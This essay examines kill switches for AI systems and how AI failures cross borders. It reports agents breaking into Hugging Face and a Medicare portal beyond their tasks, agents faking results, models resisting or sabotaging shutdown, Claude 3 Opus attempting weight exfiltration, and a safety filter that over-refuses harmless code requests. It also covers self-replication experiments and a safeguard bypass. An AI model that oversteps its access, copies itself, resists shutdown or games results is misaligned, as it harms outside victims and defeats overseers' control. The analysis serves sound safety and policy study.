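Other developers have also had breaches. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had searched for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. Meta and Google have disclosed breaches as well.

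METR has documented 44 incidents involving major developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of those agents broke out of test environments, while others faked results or acted against their users' intentions, so many of the incidents may not have harmed any outsiders. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst cases.

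By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search records of past runs going back to November 2025. With so many organisations notified, the Australian breaches are probably not the only ones that crossed a border.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 actions that agents had no permission to take in 122 runs with live internet access. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, or roughly one in twelve. Lists of incidents cannot show how often agents misbehave, because they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

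OpenAI's review of billions of runs led it to notify more than 100 organisations, which suggests a far lower rate. But the two figures measure different things, because an unsanctioned action need not affect an outsider, and many of OpenAI's runs presumably had no internet access. The review was also unfinished in October, and it can find only what OpenAI's models flag as misconduct. Neither figure is a good guide to how often a customer's agent will break into someone else's computer.

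### How serious were they?

None of these incidents caused a catastrophe. Albanese described the Medicare breach as minor, and Hugging Face's public models remained intact. Ordinary security also did much to contain the incidents. Hugging Face closed a flaw and changed its credentials, as it would have done after an attack by people, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare kept the agent out of its non-public data.

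A sceptic could add that the best-documented cases come from testing. The models that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's commercial products, and OpenAI says those safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. On that view, the cases show a need for better test environments, and the public has little to fear from the products it uses.

The argument has some force, but it doesn't help Hugging Face or Australia, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Developers will also keep testing models with safeguards off, because they need to know what the models can do before releasing them. And the Medicare agent broke into a government website during a task that any policy researcher might set, not during a hacking test.

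Kwon told the Australian hearing that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. He has a point, although the advice was awkward coming from OpenAI. A human could presumably have exploited the same flaw, and fixing it protects the portal against both human and AI attackers.

### Which failures would a kill switch have addressed?

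Failing to halt an agent is a different problem from failing to detect it, trace it or tell the victim. In the two best-documented cases, OpenAI and the victims lost time at different points.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | Live servers, credentials, private code and five customer datasets | Non-public data and parts of program files |
| Was a border crossed? | Unclear | Yes, from the US to Australia |
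| Who noticed | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI, within about eight weeks |
| Who found the source | OpenAI, on 20 July | OpenAI, from its own records, by 12 August |
| Who stopped the agents | Hugging Face shut them out; OpenAI stopped the related models between 20 and 29 July | Nobody |
| When the victim learned the source | 20 July, 7 days after the last known action | 10 September, 83 days after the breach |

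A better kill switch would have been most useful to OpenAI from 20 July, when staff had to find every version of the research model. With a central register of jobs, such as the one in Control Room, they could have seen what was running and stopped it all at once. OpenAI promised a tool for halting tests across the whole company in its August report, and Control Room followed in November. But the attack on Hugging Face was over by 20 July, so a faster stop then would only have limited the damage inside OpenAI.

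The better opportunity to stop the run came on 27 June, when staff were looking at agents that were already misbehaving and decided to let them continue. As in many of the agentic incidents that Perez studied, a stop was available and nobody used it. Staff lacked a rule about when to stop, such as the 30-minute limit that OpenAI has since introduced.

Stopping that one run might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched later. OpenAI interrupted the misbehaviour on 5 July by taking the shared service offline. But the misbehaviour resumed after the company restarted the tests two days later, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. A kill switch can prevent that mistake only if someone must also show that it is safe to turn the system back on.

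A kill switch operated by staff would not have helped in the Medicare portal incident, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. Only an automatic monitor able to halt the agent could have helped, and it would have needed to act fast. If the agent did everything between 4 and 5am, as the timeline suggests, a 30-minute review would have taken half that time. The monitor would also have had to detect that an agent with a harmless task had started doing something harmful.

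A kill switch cannot trace an attack to its source, but tracing attacks faster may take fairly little effort. Each company already held part of the evidence, and they found the match as soon as they talked. When a victim reports an AI-driven attack, developers could immediately search their logs for the victim's name instead of waiting for their own alert.

Those days of uncertainty did little political damage, partly because Hugging Face's chief executive accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

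A kill switch does not shorten the delay in telling the victim. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia, and no technical obstacle prevented it from writing sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they currently decide whether to notify, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so. Anthropic said that even without such a duty, it would tell the Australian authorities within days of detecting such an incident.

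Australia has not yet settled how long companies will have to report. Who receives the report matters as well as the deadline. OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half, then took another week to reach the officials who coordinate the response to national cyber incidents.

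## How could an unstopped failure spread between countries?

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal crossed one border and affected one website. A worse failure could spread to many countries in any of four ways. Organisations in different countries may depend on the same model or cloud provider. An agent may act on foreign systems over the internet. Copies of a model may run abroad, beyond the developer's control. Or an AI running in only one country may cause damage that spreads to others through shared markets, power grids or supply chains.

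### Four routes across a border

If hospitals in ten countries use the same hosted model to sort urgent cases and its developer releases a faulty update, they could all get the fault on the same day, even if they have no dealings with one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that failures can become correlated in this way when essential institutions share models or infrastructure. This kind of failure is the easiest to halt at its source, because one known company can withdraw the update.

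An agent that acts over the internet can cause harm in any country where it can reach a system and exploit a flaw in it. Someone has to notice the agent and trace it before anyone can halt it.

Most copies of AI models abroad come from people downloading published weights, and presumably few of these copies do any harm. But thieves could also take private weights, or an agent could copy itself to a foreign server.

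An AI system operating in only one country can also cause damage in others. In September 2003 a power line in Switzerland discharged to a tree, other lines overloaded, and within half an hour nearly all of Italy had lost power. An AI system that mismanaged one country's grid could cause blackouts in neighbouring countries in the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how such a failure can make itself worse. For example, a blackout can disrupt communications, which delays repairs to the electricity supply.

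Connected systems do not necessarily fail together, because spare capacity, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures stop many failures from spreading. Anyone who predicts that a failure will spread between countries therefore has to show which connections would carry it and why these safeguards would not stop it.

### The arithmetic of copying

A shutdown that misses a few copies of an AI system may only be temporary if those copies can make more. If 100 copies of a harmful agent were running in several countries, each carrying its own weights, and their number doubled every day, there would be 1,600 after four days.

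The governments concerned then carry out a joint stop that reaches 90% of the 1,600 copies. The remaining 160 grow back to 1,600 in about 3.3 days. In general, if a stop reaches a share *c* of the copies, the remaining 1 − *c* must multiply by 1/(1 − *c*) to make up the loss, which takes log₂(1/(1 − *c*)) doublings.

| Share of copies stopped | Survivors out of 1,600 | Days to regain 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
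| 50% | 800 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 160 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 16 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 1 or 2 | about 10 |

Cutting the number of surviving copies to a tenth delays regrowth by only another 3.3 days, so repeating a stop can be more effective than perfecting it. If the governments could reach 90% of the copies every two days, the 160 surviving copies would grow to 640, fall to 64, grow to 256 and fall to about 26. Acting early also helps, since the same 90% stop on the first day would have left 10 copies.

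All this assumes that the doubling time never changes, that every copy can reproduce, and that nobody repairs the flaws that let the copies in. These assumptions are too pessimistic, and how far they are wrong depends on what models can do. A further assumption, that the surviving copies are no harder to find than those already stopped, is probably too optimistic, since the copies that escape a search are likely to be the best hidden.

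### Can models copy themselves?

The most direct evidence comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research. The researchers told agents to break into a server, extract its login details and install a working copy of a model there, along with the program that runs it. They counted an attempt as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

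Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied itself in 16 of 48 attempts, excluding runs in which it refused. Frontier models with private weights could not copy themselves, so the researchers gave them another Qwen model's weights to install. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts, compared with 2 of 36 for Opus 4, released nine months earlier.

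The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India from three companies, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the Canadian machine. The model copied itself to the American machine, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. Each break-in used a different security flaw, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Stopping all the copies would have meant reaching operators in four countries.

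The test conditions were easier than those on the real internet. Each target had one simple flaw, ran no defensive software, and stored login details where a real website rarely would. The targets also had the powerful chips needed to run the model, and the researchers told the agent where the targets were. Air and colleagues think that finding machines with such chips would probably be the main obstacle outside the tests.

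Each further step in a chain is also less likely to succeed. In separate laboratory tests, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps. Agents can try again, so the real odds could be higher. The journey from Canada to India shows only that such a chain is possible.

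Another set of tests measured the component skills of self-replication. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 scored under 5% on simplified versions of these tasks, and two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping their access. The institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

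The AI Security Institute reported that in an earlier round of these tests, models could handle cryptocurrency but failed completely at the identity checks banks use. A copy might therefore need a human accomplice to open a bank account. Both results predate 2026 models, so they may understate what current models can do.

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents broke into a better-defended target than Palisade's, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers to run their model. Open-weight models can copy their own weights to the machines they break into, but published tests show them doing so only against easy targets. A system that could break into well-defended targets and copy its own weights there would be much more dangerous. A frontier agent might also avoid depending on its developer's computers by installing an open-weight model on the machines it breaks into, as Opus 4.6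 did in the tests.

Agents that can copy themselves may still not do so unprompted. Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate, and they report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. Some experiments have provoked attempts, however. In one that they cite, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, after training on documents suggesting that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. A criminal could also launch an agent with instructions to copy itself.

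### Why growth would slow or fail

Doubling once a day would be slow compared with laboratory results. Air and colleagues found that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make. If each copy made one attempt an hour and 19% of attempts succeeded, the number of copies would double about every four hours, as long as they could always reach another vulnerable server.

An AI system that was copying itself could not keep doubling daily for long, because every copy needs a powerful chip and few of the servers that can be reached over the internet have a suitable one. If 1,600 copies kept doubling for ten more days, there would be 1.6 million. Growth would slow before then as the easy targets ran out.

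The agents could instead rent machines. Air and colleagues put the price of hardware for the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, so 1,600 copies would cost roughly $38,000 to $77,000 a day. The agents would have to earn or steal that much, and investigators could try to trace every payment.

Defenders can repair the flaw that the copies use, and a chip running at full load for no known reason is a sign of a possible copy. If defenders remove copies faster than the copies reproduce, the outbreak dies out without a coordinated stop. But they may be slow to notice it. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. By then, an agent that copies itself in an hour could be well established.

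### Two worms of 2017

Self-spreading programs, known as worms, existed long before AI agents. Two that struck within seven weeks of each other are useful to compare because only one had an off switch.

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| How it spread | Searched the internet and local networks for Windows computers with a known flaw | Entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then moved through company networks using the same flaw and stolen passwords |
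| Reach | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | About 65 countries, with Ukraine hit hardest |
| Estimated losses | Up to about $4 billion | More than $10 billion |
| Off switch | A web address that every copy checked | None for the worm as a whole |

The WannaCry worm locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom. Before doing so, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut itself down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher in Britain, registered the address within hours to track the worm, not knowing that this would stop it. Copies that could reach the address stopped spreading, but files already locked stayed locked, and altered versions of the worm soon appeared.

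The NotPetya worm disabled systems at the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and many other organizations. The only remedy analysts found was a file with a certain name, which someone had to put on each computer before the worm reached it.

WannaCry caused smaller losses than NotPetya, but its off switch may not be the reason, because the two attacks differed in other ways. NotPetya was designed to destroy data, and it struck deep inside the networks of large companies. It also used stolen passwords, so it could infect computers that already had Microsoft's fix for the flaw. The loss figures are rough estimates made in different ways, and WannaCry reached more countries than NotPetya despite its switch.

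The episode shows the value of something that every copy depends on. Hutchins needed no order from any of the 150 countries because registering one domain worked everywhere. Agents that share a hosted model have a similar common dependency, but agents that carry their own weights do not unless somebody builds one in, which an attacker has every reason not to do.

### A fault that outlasted its withdrawal

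Withdrawing a faulty software update quickly does little for the computers it has already disabled. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to a program that runs on Windows computers around the world. Computers that received it crashed and could not restart properly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million devices.

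Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it. It did not help most of those that had already crashed, because they could not start up and download a repair. Staff had to fix many of them by hand, one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Nobody was attacking the systems that CrowdStrike's faulty update disrupted, and no AI was resisting a stop. CrowdStrike also knew which update was at fault and controlled its distribution. Few AI failures would be easier to stop, yet the disruption lasted for days. For a model that many countries share, releasing updates to a small group of customers first would probably prevent more harm than a faster kill switch.

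### Six ways for a stop to fail

Perez sets out six cases, some hypothetical and some based on real events, in which a stop fails for different reasons.

| Case | What happens | Why a stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidated portfolio | An agent sells investments faster than their owner can read the confirmations | The trades are complete before anyone reacts |
| Kitchen fire | An agent lets an oven overheat while only a child is present | The child has no account, and the oven has no manual stop |
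| Desalination plant | An agent diverts power from the plants that supply most of a country's drinking water | The plants stay down after the agent halts |
| Dual-use catastrophe | A system gets round the safeguards on a dangerous capability and uses it to cause mass harm | Evidence may be scarce, and the system may resist |
| Drifting assistant | A widely used assistant strays from its task in small, reasonable steps | No single step justifies a stop |
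| Unstable approach | A pilot continues a landing that the rules say to abandon | Nobody uses the stop that is available |

The smaller cases are also relevant to international failures. Like the child in the kitchen, the hospitals in country D can see the danger but lack the permissions to act. The pilot's mistake is also common. According to a 2017 study that Perez cites, pilots break off the landing as required in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

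### Water, power and markets

For the desalination case to happen, an agent must control how a country allocates its electricity and divert power from the plants, and human operators must fail to override it in time. The population must also have little other water.

The last of these conditions has good evidence behind it. Perez notes that a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026. The shutdown had nothing to do with AI, but it shows that a country can suddenly lose much of its water supply. There is much weaker evidence that any government would give an agent such wide control without a human check. An attacker's agent might seize control instead, but that would require a serious failure of the grid's own security.

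Stopping the AI system would help if it happened before the plants shut down. After that, stored water and manual controls would help more. Perez proposes a legal duty for utilities, hospitals and banks to maintain a minimum service, such as enough water to live on, during an AI-related interruption. Countries that share a grid would also be safer if they could disconnect from a failing neighbour.

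Financial contagion would need many firms to rely on agents that react to the same signal in the same way. If those agents all sold at once, prices would fall, and the losses would force other firms to sell, including firms abroad that hold the same assets. Part of this has already happened with simpler programs. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped cut the value of US shares by hundreds of billions of dollars in minutes, though shares regained most of that value within the hour.

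Stopping works better here than in any of the other scenarios. In 2010, an automatic five-second pause in a Chicago futures market helped end the fall, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. The pause halted trading itself, so nobody had to find the programs responsible. But a halt on one exchange does not bind exchanges in other countries, where the same assets may keep trading.

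### Cyberattacks and military escalation

For a cyberattack by AI agents to spread widely, the agents must break into real systems, copy themselves or keep control from a distance, and move faster than defenders can respond. They must also reach something people depend on. There is separate evidence for each step. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Palisade's agents copied themselves across four countries, and NotPetya caused billions of dollars in losses without any AI. Nobody has publicly documented a case that combines all the steps.

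A self-spreading AI agent is the most credible of the large scenarios because it doesn't require an AI system to turn against its operators. Criminals and governments already launch worms, and a capable agent could look for new software flaws as it spread. Such agents would be much easier to stop if they used a hosted model than if they carried their own weights.

Military escalation requires a government to mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack, or to act on a false warning from an AI system, and then to retaliate before it learns the truth. False warnings do occur. In September 1983 a Soviet system falsely reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction.

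Mistaken blame is also plausible, because finding the source of a cyberattack takes time. Britain and the United States did not publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until almost eight months after it struck. Retaliation is the least certain step, since governments have usually responded to cyberattacks with sanctions and criminal charges. The risk would be much greater during a crisis or if the attack appeared to threaten a country's nuclear forces.

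Stopping the system would limit the damage but would not show the victim who had caused it. The government of the country where the system was running would have to explain that quickly, with evidence that its rival could believe.

### Help with a biological weapon

A model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the resulting disease could spread between countries. That person would need the intent, the materials and enough laboratory skill to use the model's advice, and the weapon would have to work.

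The strongest evidence concerns the quality of the advice that models give. The AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested in 2025 could outperform human experts on questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. In its internal studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. That link may overstate how much the model helped, because more determined people may both use the model more and do better in the laboratory. Good advice also does not remove the separate obstacles of obtaining the materials and producing a usable weapon.

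A kill switch is of little use here, because turning off the model doesn't remove knowledge a person has already gained from it. A developer can close a suspicious account earlier, while the person is still asking for help.

Safeguards that block dangerous requests matter more, and they have improved unevenly. The institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. This took 10 minutes of expert time for one model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

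### Lasting loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews several versions of the idea. In active loss of control, the system undermines the people meant to direct it. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising it properly, perhaps because they have come to rely on it. Either can happen suddenly or build up over years.

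An AI system can actively spread a failure between countries only if it pursues aims its operators do not share, can get the resources to act on them, and can avoid or survive attempts to stop it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on motive, harmful capability and ability to evade monitoring. It multiplied the three scores, on the theory that danger requires all three. It also ran each model through 400 simulated cases, counting a failure only when the model completed a harmful task and a monitor missed it.

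The combined score correlated closely with how often a model failed (0.84). Capability alone did not explain the differences, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed less often than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had similar capabilities. The study is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how likely any of them is to escape control in the real world, where monitoring may be better and opportunities fewer.

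AI models have also resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. In an experiment that Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials to finish a task. In other tests, which used realistic and harmless situations, the rate of misconduct linked to avoiding shutdown was about 16%. The artificial tests therefore seem to exaggerate the problem, but 16% would still be far too high for a system that runs a power grid.

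The broadest expert assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February 2026. It drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. According to a summary by AI Governance Tracker (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), it concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a full loss of control, though they were getting better at some of the skills involved. Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). The report came before Palisade's experiment and the attack on Hugging Face. Both make some of the necessary capabilities look closer, but neither involved a system that nobody could stop.

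A stop has to work before control is lost, while the system still runs on known machines, because no reliable stop exists afterwards. Control can also be lost passively. A switch may exist throughout, but people become less and less willing to use it because they cannot manage without the system. In that case, practising with the system turned off might help more than better engineering.

Even a lasting loss of control would not necessarily lead to human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people live in many places and can adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction must explain why people would fail to survive and recover. They offer no probability, and there is no good basis for one.

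### The case against alarm

METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025 and judged it unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by copying itself out of control, according to AI Democratic Governance's *Resource Acquisition*. This is the main reason to doubt that a failure would spread that way. To pose that risk, the model would have to be misaligned, escape, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If each of these had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000.

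Developers seem to have become less worried about self-replication as well. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic no longer treats it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it. No publicly known AI system has spread across the internet by copying itself and stayed beyond control.

METR's conclusion was reasonable for GPT-5, which failed all 47 of its attempts in Palisade's tests. But GPT-5.4, released seven months later, succeeded in 12 of 36. The conditions are also related, because a model that is good at breaking into computers is probably also better at acquiring resources and evading shutdown. A person who launches an agent on purpose can supply the motive, the money and the first computer, so the agent has far fewer conditions to meet. There is therefore much more reason to doubt that an AI system could escape and spread by itself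 than that one could spread after somebody releases it.

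## What harm can a shutdown do abroad?

A government may want to switch off a capable model before anyone misuses it. The US government did roughly that in June 2026, and people in every other country lost access to two of the world's most capable models overnight.

### Nearly three weeks without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations to use for defending computer systems.

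Amazon, which Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe as one of Anthropic's top investors, raised the alarm. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. Nolan (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about this on 11 June.

Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A company source gave the timing in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. A formal order followed at about 5.20 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

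Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, wherever located, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud business to cut off access in all regions, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*.

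Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to a copy of the letter cited in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also worried that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos and that foreign developers might replicate its capabilities, according to press reports collected in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*.

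Anthropic complied, but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the bypass as narrow and the flaws it had exposed as minor and already known. It said that recalling models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

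Anthropic later published its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's report included one working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every other model that Anthropic tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the order did nothing to keep that particular help from Chinese military intelligence. The tests don't resolve the wider fear that someone would find a better bypass or copy the model's abilities.

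On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

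Foreign users of Mythos 5 waited longer to regain access. Canada's national cybersecurity centre had gained access to Mythos just over a week before the order. When Fable 5 returned, BetaKit was still trying to find out whether Canadian organisations had Mythos back, according to its article *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*.

### What users abroad lost

There is little evidence of serious practical harm. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports the British MP Al Carns's statement that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost Fable 5, but it names no hospital and describes no effect on patients. *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (IO+, 2026) judged that the immediate economic effect in Europe would be limited because the models had been available for only three days.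 Anthropic's older models kept working throughout.

The damage to trust was greater. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said others can unplug infrastructure they control. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a US cut-off seriously (*‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, 2026). In India, the software founder Sridhar Vembu urged his government to make sure organisations adopt smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese (The Indian Express, *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order*, 2026).

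Vembu's advice is sensible for an Indian company, but following it makes AI models harder to stop in an emergency. If governments shut down hosted models on weak evidence, they will push foreign users towards models that no government can shut down.

### How a missing model interrupts a service

The same order would do much more damage if it applied to a model that organisations had relied on for a year. Many organisations use models only through software that automatically sends requests to a named model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies in June to search their internal tools and customer systems for such connections.

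Suppose a hospital's software sends every referral letter to a model, which rates how urgent the case is. If the developer withdraws the model, the software gets an error message instead of a rating, and letters may pile up unread. The software may instead switch automatically to another model, but nobody at the hospital has tested how well that one recognises urgent cases. Doctors could also read the letters themselves, if the hospital still has enough doctors free.

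A bank that uses a model to screen payments for fraud would have to hold up its customers' money or let payments through unchecked. A benefits office might miss a payment date. These organisations would all need a replacement on the same day, and other providers may not have the capacity to serve them.

Hospitals have lost essential software before, though not through an AI shutdown. When the WannaCry worm locked computers in England's National Health Service in 2017, hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Most of those computers held records that staff needed for every patient, so losing an AI assistant would usually be less serious. The gap would narrow as hospitals relied on the assistant for more of their work.

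### Abrupt and staged halts

An abrupt halt can leave work half done. An agent moving patient records to a new system might have deleted a batch from the old one before writing it to the new one. An agent paying suppliers might have sent the money without recording the payment, so the next person pays again.

In a staged halt, operators first stop the agent from taking new tasks and let it finish or reverse the ones it has begun. They then check the results, withdraw its credentials and turn it off. For a service used in many countries, the developer could first stop accepting new customers, then cut off those who can easily manage without the model, and cut off hospitals and emergency services last.

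A staged halt is dangerous if the system itself is doing the harm. An agent that is deleting a hospital's files should be stopped immediately, and one that resists shutdown could use the delay to copy itself elsewhere. A staged halt makes more sense when officials fear what some users might do later, as they did in June. It would have given hostile users a few more days with Fable 5, but officials could have examined Amazon's evidence while the model was still running.

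### False alarms

Even a very accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms if dangerous events are rare. Suppose a developer monitors a million agent runs a day and 10 of them are dangerous. If the monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags one harmless run in every thousand, it raises about 1,009 alarms, and fewer than 1% of them are real.

This matters little if each alarm stops only the run that caused it, but it would be intolerable if each one shut the model down for every customer in the world. So developers can reasonably automate narrow stops, but a person needs to look at the evidence before a broad one.

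People also raise false alarms. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, argues that there was no real bypass in June, because Amazon's researchers had in effect asked the model to "fix this code". He still thinks the White House must be able to order a model offline when it has a good reason. That seems right, because officials who hear of a threat can't always wait for two weeks of testing, though some of their precautions will prove unnecessary.

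### Political and commercial abuse

A shutdown is harder to excuse if its real purpose is to punish a company. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Defense Department then designated it a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). President Trump had called it a "Radical Left AI company". Officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity, and they complained about its attitude as well as its model (*They screwed us*, 2026).

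None of this proves that the order was political. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, so the government's concern was not limited to Anthropic. But a customer in Finland or India lost the model whatever the reason, and had no way to tell whether the order was a security measure or the result of a quarrel.

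Companies could also abuse a shutdown power by reporting a competitor's model for a weakness that their own models share. There is no sign that Amazon did this, and as an investor in Anthropic it stood to lose from the company's troubles. Officials could guard against such abuse by testing rival models for the same weakness before ordering a broad shutdown.

### Attacks on the switch itself

Someone may also attack the switch, as hackers did at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Their software, Triton, let them reprogram the plant's safety controllers remotely.

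Each controller had a physical key that could prevent reprogramming, but someone had left the keys in the position that allowed it. An accidental shutdown happened in June, but nobody traced it to Triton at the time. Another in August exposed the software. In 2020 the US government imposed sanctions on a Russian state research institute over the attack.

An intruder who seized the shutdown system of a widely used AI model could block a legitimate shutdown, or cut off hospitals and banks that use the model in dozens of countries at once.

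Developers could require two people in different places to approve a worldwide stop, which would make it harder for one intruder to trigger. But each added approver slows down a genuine stop and is another person an attacker could obstruct to prevent it.

### Stopping too late and stopping wrongly

A simple calculation shows what is at stake in the decision. Let *p* be the probability that a system will cause a catastrophe if it keeps running, *L* the loss from that catastrophe, *a* the share of the loss that a shutdown would avert, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. On average, stopping pays when

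*p* × *a* × *L* > *C*,

or when *p* is greater than *C* / (*aL*).

If people can get the same dangerous help from another model, the share averted, *a*, is close to zero, and withdrawing one model isn't justified, however likely the catastrophe is. The dispute between Anthropic and the government was largely about *a*.

The answer also depends on whose losses the government counts. In the two cases below, country A decides whether to shut down a model that its company runs. The figures are invented and are in billions of dollars.

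| | Loss averted in A | Loss averted abroad | Shutdown cost in A | Shutdown cost abroad | Lowest *p* that justifies a stop, counting only A | Lowest *p*, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users are abroad | 80 | 20 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Most victims are abroad | 5 | 95 | 2 | 1 | 40% | 3% |

In the first case, a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough for A to shut the model down, because the shutdown would cost A $0.4 billion and avert an expected loss of $0.8 billion at home. But it would cost the world as a whole $3 billion and avert an expected loss of only $1 billion, so A should leave the model running.

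In the second case, A lets the model run even if the chance is 10%, because stopping it would avert an expected $0.5 billion in harm at home and cost A $2 billion. For the world as a whole, stopping it would avert an expected $10 billion in harm and cost $3 billion. A government that ignores the effects on foreigners can therefore be too quick to stop a model that foreigners mainly use, or too slow to stop one that mainly puts them at risk.

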